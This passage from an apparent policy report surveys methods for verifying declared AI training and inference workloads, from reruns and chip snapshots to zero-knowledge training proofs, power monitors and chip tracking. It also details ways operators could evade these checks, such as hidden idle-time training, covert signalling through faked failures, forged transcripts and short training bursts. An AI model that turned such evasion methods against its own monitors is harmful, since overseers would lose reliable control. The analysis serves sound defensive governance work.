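| Activation-DiFR | Under 1 to about 7 bytes per token | 4-bit weights within about 4 tokens, an 8-bit cache within about 20 | Text written by another model |

The error rates aren't directly comparable, because Ong and colleagues tested mostly large changes and Karvonen and colleagues tested subtler ones. In a direct comparison, Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's detection rate with 25–75% less data. The hardest case to detect was an 8-bit cache on a mixture-of-experts model when the operator used an A100 and the verifier used an H200. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect it reliably, and TOPLOC needed 32.

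A more serious weakness of TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR is that they show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated it. An undeclared model could generate a reply, and the declared model could then process it once to produce valid records. This wouldn't save an operator much computing, but it would defeat a rule that allows only approved models. Token-DiFR should detect it, since the undeclared model would have to pick the same tokens as the declared one to pass.

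Karvonen and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 1% of batches. That may be acceptable for a customer comparing cloud companies, but a treaty verifier who tested 3,200 replies a day separately at that rate would raise 32 false alarms a day, each of which might need an investigation. Averaging over many replies would reduce false alarms but would also make a few falsified replies among thousands of genuine ones harder to notice.

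The verifier also has to decide what counts as honest variation. For one model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face Transformers changed the results about as much as switching to an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded Hugging Face from the implementations they counted as honest in their main analysis. An operator who persuaded the verifier to accept a noisier implementation could cheat more without being detected.

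### Work that never crosses the boundary

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 H100s serves a chatbot by day and sits idle for eight hours at night. At 40% utilisation, it could train the 7-billion-parameter model on about 270 billion tokens in one night. If the training data are already on the cluster's disks and the new weights stay there, nothing passes through the gateway.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. If the new model answered customers, random audits would eventually find replies that the declared model doesn't reproduce. Exporting its weights openly would produce 14 GB of traffic that the operator couldn't explain.

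Some results are small enough to leave the cluster despite the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If the operator can fake such failures and choose the token at which each reply breaks off, it can send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 150 characters a day. That is too little to export a model but enough to send a password or a decision. The gateway also does not limit hidden information in incoming prompts, so outsiders could send instructions or data to a secret job. It depends on guards and sensors to stop people from carrying out disks or signalling by radio or through the power cables.

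Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful reruns would show that the cluster had no time for hidden work. That holds only if the declared work nearly fills the cluster and the verifier knows how fast it could have run. The verifier can time the declared work on its own GPUs, and this is more useful when reruns are exact, because an operator can't easily declare slow kernels and use fast ones that round differently. A faster kernel that adds numbers in the same order would still go unnoticed, and an idle GPU leaves nothing to rerun. Cankaya proposes simulating how busy the declared work should have kept the hardware and comparing this with the tokens produced, but the related research was still unpublished when the working paper appeared.

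A larger version of the memory test for single GPUs could cover some of the idle time. The verifier fills a server's entire memory and disks with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces on a short deadline. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, the fastest disks take several microseconds, and borrowing memory from another server adds one or two microseconds. While the random data remain in place, the GPUs have no room to train. Filling the disks also erases any weights saved from earlier training.

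Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a group of servers with random data would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours. The test therefore suits quiet periods much better than busy ones. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's. Flash drives may also have spare capacity that the random data don't reach.

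The verifier can also limit hidden work by making the monitored groups smaller. Cankaya suggests that an inference cluster could consist of separate groups of a few hundred accelerators, each with its own tap. A hidden training run would then have to stay within one group or send its gradients through a tap. At 40% utilisation, a group of 300 H100s would need about 26 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller groups do not prevent small jobs, such as the 3.6-hour fine-tuning run on eight GPUs. They are also unsuitable for a cluster declared for large-scale training, because thousands of its GPUs have to exchange data at every step.

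## Checking a training run against a specification fixed in advance

A cluster declared for large-scale training needs a check on the training itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a method in which each chip keeps a small record of what it was training, and the developer must later account for every record an inspector finds. Much of the later work builds on this method.

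At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the work, copies the model's weights from the chip's memory to the developer's own storage, and keeps a hash of the copy on the chip. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a section of the weights.

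For each hash an inspector reads, the developer must supply a transcript of the training run that produced the hashed weights. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and its settings, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier reruns some of the segments between checkpoints to confirm that the declared training leads from one checkpoint to the next. It then checks the transcript against the rules, such as a cap on total FLOP.

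Unlike a sample of declared chats, this method can reveal undeclared training, because the chips save snapshots whether or not the developer declares the run. But it needs firmware that the developer can't disable and a complete list of chips, so governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards. Shavit also found no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the method would guarantee nothing about them.

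### How many chips to inspect

An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, so Shavit's inspectors examine chips in person for signs of tampering. They don't have to examine every chip, because a single hash from a prohibited run is enough to expose it.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly spends a year on a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The number of inspections follows in four steps:

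1. The run needs 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip belongs to it with probability 0.314%.
2. A chip saves no snapshot in 30 days with probability e⁻³, or 5%, so 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one.
3. One inspection therefore finds an incriminating hash with probability q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298.
4. All n inspections miss the run with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of detection, this must be at most 0.1, so n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − q), or about 771.

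The 771 inspections come to about 63 every 30 days and cover less than 1% of the chips in a year. The assumption that chips run at full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run would need 785 chips and the same number of inspections would catch it with a probability of 99.7%. Training more slowly on fewer chips hardly helps the developer avoid detection, because each chip is then in use for more rounds of inspection.

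The table gives Shavit's figures for runs of different sizes, again for a 90% chance of detection.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The method suits very large runs, since finding the smallest run in the table would mean inspecting about a quarter of all chips every year. Shavit estimated that finding runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, on chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

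The guarantee is weaker for runs only slightly above a legal limit. If the rules allow 10²⁵ FLOP, a snapshot from the first 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated detection rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations has to base the calculation on a lower figure and inspect more chips.

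### What a transcript has to prove

Rerunning every declared run in full would take as much computing as all the developers used together. Even then, the results would usually differ slightly because of rounding. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare a rerun segment with the developer's version by calculating

error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

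where W₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₂ is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. If both versions moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold.

As with rechecked operations, a small sample of segments catches only widespread falsification. If the verifier reruns three randomly chosen segments out of 100, it has a 49% chance of including at least one false segment when 20 are false, but only a 3% chance when one is false.

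A more serious threat is a false transcript in which every segment reproduces correctly. A developer that trained on prohibited data could look for a different history, with harmless data or less computing, that ends at the same weights. It might claim that the weights in a snapshot are the random numbers that training starts from, or present one long run as several short ones. The verifier therefore has to establish that the transcript leads to the recorded weights and that the developer could not have found a different transcript that also leads to them.

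*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced segment reruns to settle who had trained a model, which is a less demanding purpose. It counts a forgery as dishonest only if making it takes less computing than honest training. That is reasonable for a thief who wants to avoid the computing that training requires. A developer hiding a treaty violation might use more computing on the forgery than on the run itself, and it also has the real transcript to work from. Later researchers found forgeries that passed the check even for its original purpose.

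### Testing for false training data

Choi and colleagues developed tests that need less computation, so a verifier can apply them to every segment. The main test relies on memorisation. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For each segment, the verifier measures how well the model predicts a sample of the declared data compared with text it was not trained on. The model's advantage on the declared data should be greatest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment.

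The tests need only forward passes. With a 1% sample of the data, they take about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any segments the verifier reruns. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 checkpoints.

| False element of the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Parts of two separate runs joined together | Detected from a jump in the weights and a missing memory of earlier data |
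| Invented checkpoints | Detected because the model had not memorised the declared data |
| Data that the model never saw | Detected when as little as 5% of a segment was missing |
| Omission of data that the model did see | Missed by the memorisation test, detected by rerunning the segment |

The last row concerns completeness within a single run. The verifier can't test whether a model memorised text that the developer never disclosed. Rerunning a segment revealed undeclared program code equal to 5% of the segment's data, or about 25 million tokens, but the verifier has to choose a segment that contains the undeclared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

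To make alternative training histories harder to find, Choi and colleagues have the developer hash all the data and use the hash to generate the random starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of the data changes the order completely, so the developer can't design a substitute dataset that leads to weights chosen in advance. The memorisation tests then check whether the checkpoints match the required order.

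Choi and colleagues present these methods as a toolkit, without a proof that they are secure. A combination of forgeries might pass tests that catch each one separately, and the methods cannot detect very small additions, such as a hidden backdoor. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, up to the billion parameters tested, but seemed to weaken towards the end of training. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, since the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it, but states that insist on inspecting the verification software may not accept secret tests.

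Confidentiality is another difficulty because the verifier needs the data, the weights and the code. Shavit proposes running the checks on a sealed cluster that both parties trust, similar to the audit environment for declared inference. The cluster would need hardware that can reproduce segments of the developer's training, and that hardware might be expensive or proprietary.

### A zero-knowledge proof of training

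A zero-knowledge proof could replace the shared cluster. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that the weights behind a published hash reach a certain test score while keeping the weights secret. An honest developer can always produce a convincing proof, and the chance that a dishonest one convinces the verifier of a false claim is negligible.

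*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes such proofs for the main training phase of large dense models. Before the run, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a private specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification describes every operation in a training step, including the number formats and the order in which the GPUs add numbers. It resembles a declared compute graph for one step, except that the verifier sees only the hash.

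Hash trees allow checks on small parts of this material later. The software hashes each piece of data, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The developer can then show that a value belongs to the tree by supplying one neighbouring hash for each level, or about 30 hashes for a tree of a billion values.

During training, the developer publishes roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer could invent consistent records for work that never took place, so a device controlled by the auditor also hashes the traffic between servers, and the developer's records have to match it.

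The scheme uses three types of proof:

- A genesis proof ties the specification to a real execution. After the developer has published its hash, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. This establishes nothing about later steps.
- A step proof covers part or all of a later step of the auditor's choice. It establishes that the results follow from the published weights and data and, where they crossed the network, that they match the recorded traffic.
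- An ex-ante attestation is a promise made before the run, such as a maximum number of FLOP or the absence of reinforcement learning. Each step proof includes a check that the promise still holds, for instance by adding the step's FLOP to a running total.

When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it on its own GPUs and gives the intermediate values to the proof software. The software checks them against the published roots and recalculates a random selection. For most large matrix products, it checks 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

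Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, then using whole-number equations to check that the GPU rounded correctly. This avoids the whole-number approximation in earlier proof systems. The method requires GPUs to get exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, settings that guarantee this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

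The table gives their estimates for a $100 million run of a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable arithmetic | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing of intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges, most of them covering one operation | $326,000 |
| Storage for the weights of the last 100 steps | $50,000 a year |

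### Is this practical for the largest models?

Most other assessments are far more pessimistic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the work of training by about 500,000. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the ones before. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. They consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

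These assessments are less contradictory than they seem, because the new proposal's low estimate depends on leaving nearly all training steps, including their backward passes, unproven. Proving one full step would cost about $14,000 and take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

Checking a random sample of steps is a reasonable compromise for some rules but not for others. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 0.004%. But if only one of 100,000 steps is false, the chance of catching it is 1%.

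A cap on total computing is much easier to enforce, because breaking it requires many false steps. A developer who secretly trains on twice the declared data must use undeclared data in about half of the steps. Seven random checks of the input data would expose this with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2%. If the undeclared data add 10%, the auditor needs 49 checks for about the same probability. The device on the network can also count steps, since training across many servers produces traffic at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for a compute cap would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

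Apart from the slowdown for repeatable arithmetic, these costs are mostly estimates. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to start with a model of just a million parameters, and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems, including how to match network traffic to the calculations that produced it, and hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months.

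The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and traffic inside a server. These exclusions cover much of what leading developers do. A training job that fits on one server would produce no traffic for the auditor's device to record.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a property of the finished model. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The developer can't tune the model to the test because it commits to the weights first. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

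The computation this proof requires does not grow with the length of the training run, but the proof contains no information about the run, such as how much computing went into the model or which data the developer used. It could still support a rule that a model must refuse certain requests.

### Changing the plan during a run

A specification fixed before a run has to allow for problems that a transcript written afterward could simply record. Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers also sometimes lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, when training becomes unstable. None of these proposals contains full rules for such changes, but some of their mechanisms would help.

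After a crash, the developer loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. A specification could permit this if the developer has already published the checkpoint's hash and the record includes the abandoned steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also have the developer commit to the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, so that it can repeat the steps exactly.

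Simply allowing extra computing for restarts would be much too generous. If each of the 466 interruptions wasted five minutes of training, the loss would be about 39 hours, or 3% of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put Llama 3's training run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 3% allowance would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 27 trillion tokens.

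A specification can handle foreseeable changes by stating a rule instead of a fixed value. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already do this for some settings that software adjusts automatically during training. Similarly, a specification could require the developer to halve the learning rate whenever the model's error rises above a certain level, and the verifier could check that it did. If an unforeseen change is needed, the developer could publish the hash of an amended specification before the change takes effect, so that it can't invent an explanation afterward to fit the result.

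If the developer could amend anything, the original specification would mean little. One solution is to keep the public promises fixed and let the developer amend only the private details. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect the FLOP per token, so it doesn't threaten a compute cap. A larger model, a new data source or a phase of reinforcement learning might break a rule, so the verifier should approve it first. The developer needs to record even minor changes, because Choi and colleagues warn that misreported settings might help hide undeclared data.

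A developer may also want to add data that did not exist when the run began. Choi and colleagues allow for this by treating each new batch of data as a separate dataset with its own hash and its own random order. The developer must fix each dataset before training on it, and each must be large enough that the developer can't find a convenient order by trial and error.

Hardware faults are harder to deal with. Chips occasionally return a wrong result without warning, and a single such error looks the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 of these errors in a run of Llama 3's size. If the run has 100,000 steps and the auditor checks 1,000 of them, one to ten of the checked steps would contain an accidental error. The developer probably could not prove those steps, because a correct rerun would not match the published roots.

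The verifier therefore can't treat every failed proof as a violation. But if it excuses failures in 1% of steps, whatever the cause, a developer could train on about 156 billion undeclared tokens in a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A better rule might excuse isolated arithmetic errors but not input data from outside the declared dataset, since a chip error would not normally replace one text with another. The verifier could also look for patterns, because accidental errors should occur at random or follow known faults such as overheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a reliable test of this kind an open problem.

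If a developer can't supply the data behind a hash the auditor selected, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count this as a failed check and don't allow the auditor to pick another hash. Otherwise a developer could delete incriminating data and blame a broken disk. An honest developer would therefore need backups, or checkpoints from which it can reproduce the missing values exactly. Backups would need a lot of storage, since the 100 most recent sets of weights alone take up 81 TB.

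In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can hash that data in advance. Shavit leaves this problem unsolved, as do Choi and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest specifying the procedure in advance instead, including the random seeds and the scoring method. Given the same weights and seeds, the model should produce the same text, which the proof could then check. They would start with tasks that can be scored mechanically, such as writing a program that must pass tests. If another model assigns the scores, that model needs a verified training run of its own.

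## Cloud providers and treaty inspectors as verifiers

The verifier could be a cloud company checking its customers or a state checking a rival. Both could use many of the same instruments, but the cloud company owns the machines it monitors, while the state has to negotiate access.

### A cloud company that checks its customers

Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud companies a role like that of banks under anti-money-laundering rules. A bank must identify its customers, keep records and block illicit payments. A cloud company would record how much computing each large customer uses, check what the customer claims about its work, and restrict customers who break the rules. The proposal covers only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

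The customer would declare its workload to the cloud provider, which already has most of the sensors needed to check it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers routinely record the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours of use, the network layout, the power draw and the network traffic. Classifiers have used such readings to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though only where customers weren't trying to hide the training.

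If the readings contradict the declaration, the cloud provider can ask the customer for an explanation, suspend the account or inform a regulator. Providers already suspend accounts for other reasons, and they can reverse a mistaken suspension within hours.

A customer can avoid attention by splitting its work between providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer could in theory have presented the training as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Each provider would have seen only small jobs, so providers would have had to share information to detect the whole run.

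Many leading developers also own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would then be checking itself. A regulator would need its own evidence, and the owner can forge telemetry.

### A state that checks a rival

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following an agreement on AI development. To check each other's declarations, the two states would need the confidential technology that Baker and colleagues propose, which would show whether the work complied without revealing how the model was built. Both states would examine the sensors before installation.

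Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into the AI chips.
2. Taps on the network between chips.
3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering by each state.

A full version of each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. However, the layers are only "largely" independent, because the network taps and the analogue sensors would probably both rely on small trusted clusters to analyse their data. An operator who compromised those clusters could defeat both layers.

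The layers that involve people need the least new technology, but their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a restriction that requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, much as Cankaya proposes, but would also make the connections between groups very slow. A chatbot needs little outside bandwidth. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per token, a 128-chip group would send out about 51 MB a second. Training a 405-billion-parameter model across several groups would mean exchanging 810 GB of gradients, which would take 4.4 hours at 51 MB a second.

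Training methods that need less communication weaken this restriction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites INTELLECT-1, a training project whose machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. If each group could send 1 GB a second, the 810 GB would take 13.5 minutes, well within that interval. The bandwidth limit would therefore have to be close to what the chatbot needs.

A treaty verifier can ask for an explanation, request an inspection, publish its suspicions or leave the agreement, but it can't suspend a rival's account. A false accusation could do serious damage.

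| | Cloud company and customer | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the declaration | The cloud company, which may report to a regulator | The other state or a joint body, preferably through confidential technology |
| Who owns the sensors | The cloud company | The verifier or both states, after joint vetting |
| What the operator controls | Its own software | The building, the machines and the software |
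| What follows a mismatch | Questions, suspension or a report to the regulator | Questions, an inspection, then a political decision |

### How many alarms a cluster would raise

Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. If an inspector needed ten minutes to clear each one, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times, which is about two-thirds of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectorate in 2021.

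This extrapolation is very rough because it is based on one event. The 95% confidence interval runs from one alarm in about 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours, or from 29 to 6,300 alarms an hour for 10,000 GPUs. The false alarm also occurred while the GPU was idle, as it was for 95% of the test, whereas a commercial cluster would be busy much of the time.

The test used one GPU on one day, so it doesn't show how much GPUs differ. A few badly matched GPUs might cause most of the alarms. A software update could also change the power draw of thousands of GPUs at once and set off all their alarms.

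The verifier could reduce the number of alarms by using one probe for each server of eight GPUs, which would take 1,250 probes for the cluster. If each probe had the same false-alarm rate as Kimpson's, they would raise about 140 false alarms an hour. But nobody has measured the rate for a shared probe, and training on one GPU would be harder to notice among the currents of seven others.

Pooling alarms instead of currents would avoid that loss of detail. Every GPU would keep its own probe, but the verifier would investigate only when several GPUs in the same server started an alarm within the same minute. Each GPU has a 1/528 chance of starting a false alarm in any given minute. If false alarms are independent, the cluster would produce about 7.5 cases an hour with at least two alarms, and one case every 35 hours with at least three. A software update would break the independence assumption,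 and an operator could evade the rule by training on only one or two GPUs per server.

Requiring alarms to last longer would also reduce false alarms, but it could miss short episodes of hidden training. Kimpson's monitor flagged about 0.1% of idle windows, or about 30 seconds over the whole test, so the false alarm must have been brief. Discarding alarms shorter than ten minutes would have removed it, but would also have missed all 188 hidden training episodes that the monitor detected, because none lasted more than four minutes.

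An operator who knew the rule could train in nine-minute bursts. The verifier could respond by adding up the time each GPU spends in alarm over a day. A daily total suits rules about large training runs, which last for weeks, much better than rules about short fine-tuning jobs. It wouldn't help if an alarm continued because the declared software had changed. The verifier would then have to make a new reference recording.

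### How nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. At plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, the figures rarely match exactly, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore calculate how large a difference measurement errors could explain.

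If the difference is larger than that, inspectors ask the operator to account for it, examine the records and measure again. If doubts remain, the agency can request a special inspection, which may include places the state hasn't declared. The agency's Board of Governors, not the inspectors, decides whether the state has broken the agreement. The board represents member states and can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.

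In 1992, analyses by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors didn't match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked for explanations and, in February 1993, requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or define refusal as a violation in itself.

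A procedure for AI alarms could follow a similar order:

1. The verifier tests the monitor with a known job, to rule out a faulty probe or a bad reference recording.
2. The operator explains what ran at the time of the alarm.
3. The verifier reruns some of the work from that period, using data whose hashes the operator handed over before the alarm.
4. Inspectors visit the site if the explanation and the reruns don't agree.
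5. A joint political body decides whether there was a violation.

The third step is more important for AI than its nuclear equivalent. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again a month later, but a finished computation may leave nothing to measure. Without adequate records, no one could prove whether an operator had complied. The agreement would therefore have to specify which records operators must keep and make failure to produce them a violation in itself.

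A cloud company could use a shorter version of the procedure and pause a suspicious job while it waits for an answer. But if it paused jobs at every alarm, honest customers would soon move to a provider that didn't.

### Secrecy, surveillance and cost

The most common objection to verification is that it would expose trade secrets, whether to a rival state or to a cloud company that also develops AI. Heim and colleagues reply that basic checks don't require access to code or data, and Baker and colleagues would have sealed equipment run more detailed checks and report only a verdict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

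O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might also use monitoring to infringe on citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activity. They think regulators can limit this danger by monitoring only high-end AI chips for data centres, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Baker and colleagues would likewise limit monitoring to large-scale computing, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement that the equipment makes possible.

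But a narrow scope leaves more room for evasion. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade a ban might spread its training over many small sites, and that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Better methods for distributed training would therefore strengthen the surveillance objection.

The cost is hard to estimate because much of the equipment doesn't exist. For some mechanisms, the delay may matter more than the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them.

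O'Gara and colleagues argue that verification could also benefit chip companies financially. If a government could confirm how foreign customers used the companies' chips, it might have less reason to ban sales to them. They concede that a government would probably need an extremely high level of confidence before lifting existing export controls.

### Chips that nobody declares

None of these checks can detect work on chips the verifier doesn't know about. At 40% utilisation, about 7,900 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

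Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. They could then count the chips on site and install cameras to check that none leave. Distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips, because a developer can train a model across many small sites that would each be hard to find.

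Counting chips is not always reliable. US prosecutors allege that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that some of them went on to China. They also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

A location check makes this kind of substitution harder. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. In optical fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate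 that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The location check confirms where a chip is, but not what it is computing. The verifier will notice that a chip has stopped answering only if the chip is on its register. Whistleblowers could help find unregistered chips. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

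### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The table gives its ratings for those most relevant to checking workloads.

| Rating | What the rating means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud usage records, classification of cooperative customers' workloads, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
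| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Classification that resists disguise, identity checks on customers, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters built for governance, attested workloads, proofs of training, flexHEG |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear route to a product | Networking limits built into chips, training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

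A cloud company could start with the mechanisms in the first row. A treaty verifier could start with inspections, but most of the technical checks it needs are in the third row. The "near-term" rating for classification that resists disguise may be optimistic, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected some unfamiliar disguises poorly. The paper also noted that no published study had measured false alarms in power-based detection of training. Kimpson has since measured them, but only for one GPU.

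### What the rules required in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no US law or export rule required AI operators to declare their workloads and submit to runtime checks, and neither did the September White House accord, the new US–China dialogue or Nvidia's commitments on chip tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to verify them.

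Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might choose to examine how a company uses its chips, but these commitments don't include workload declarations or runtime checks.

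The US–China agreement of the same month covers communication. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and for a channel to report AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents before the channel could work.

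The closest thing to a workload declaration is part of a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

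The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but anyone who uses the exemption has to report it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The report therefore declares the type of workload. The government relies on paperwork to enforce the wider rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns each one. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before proceeding.

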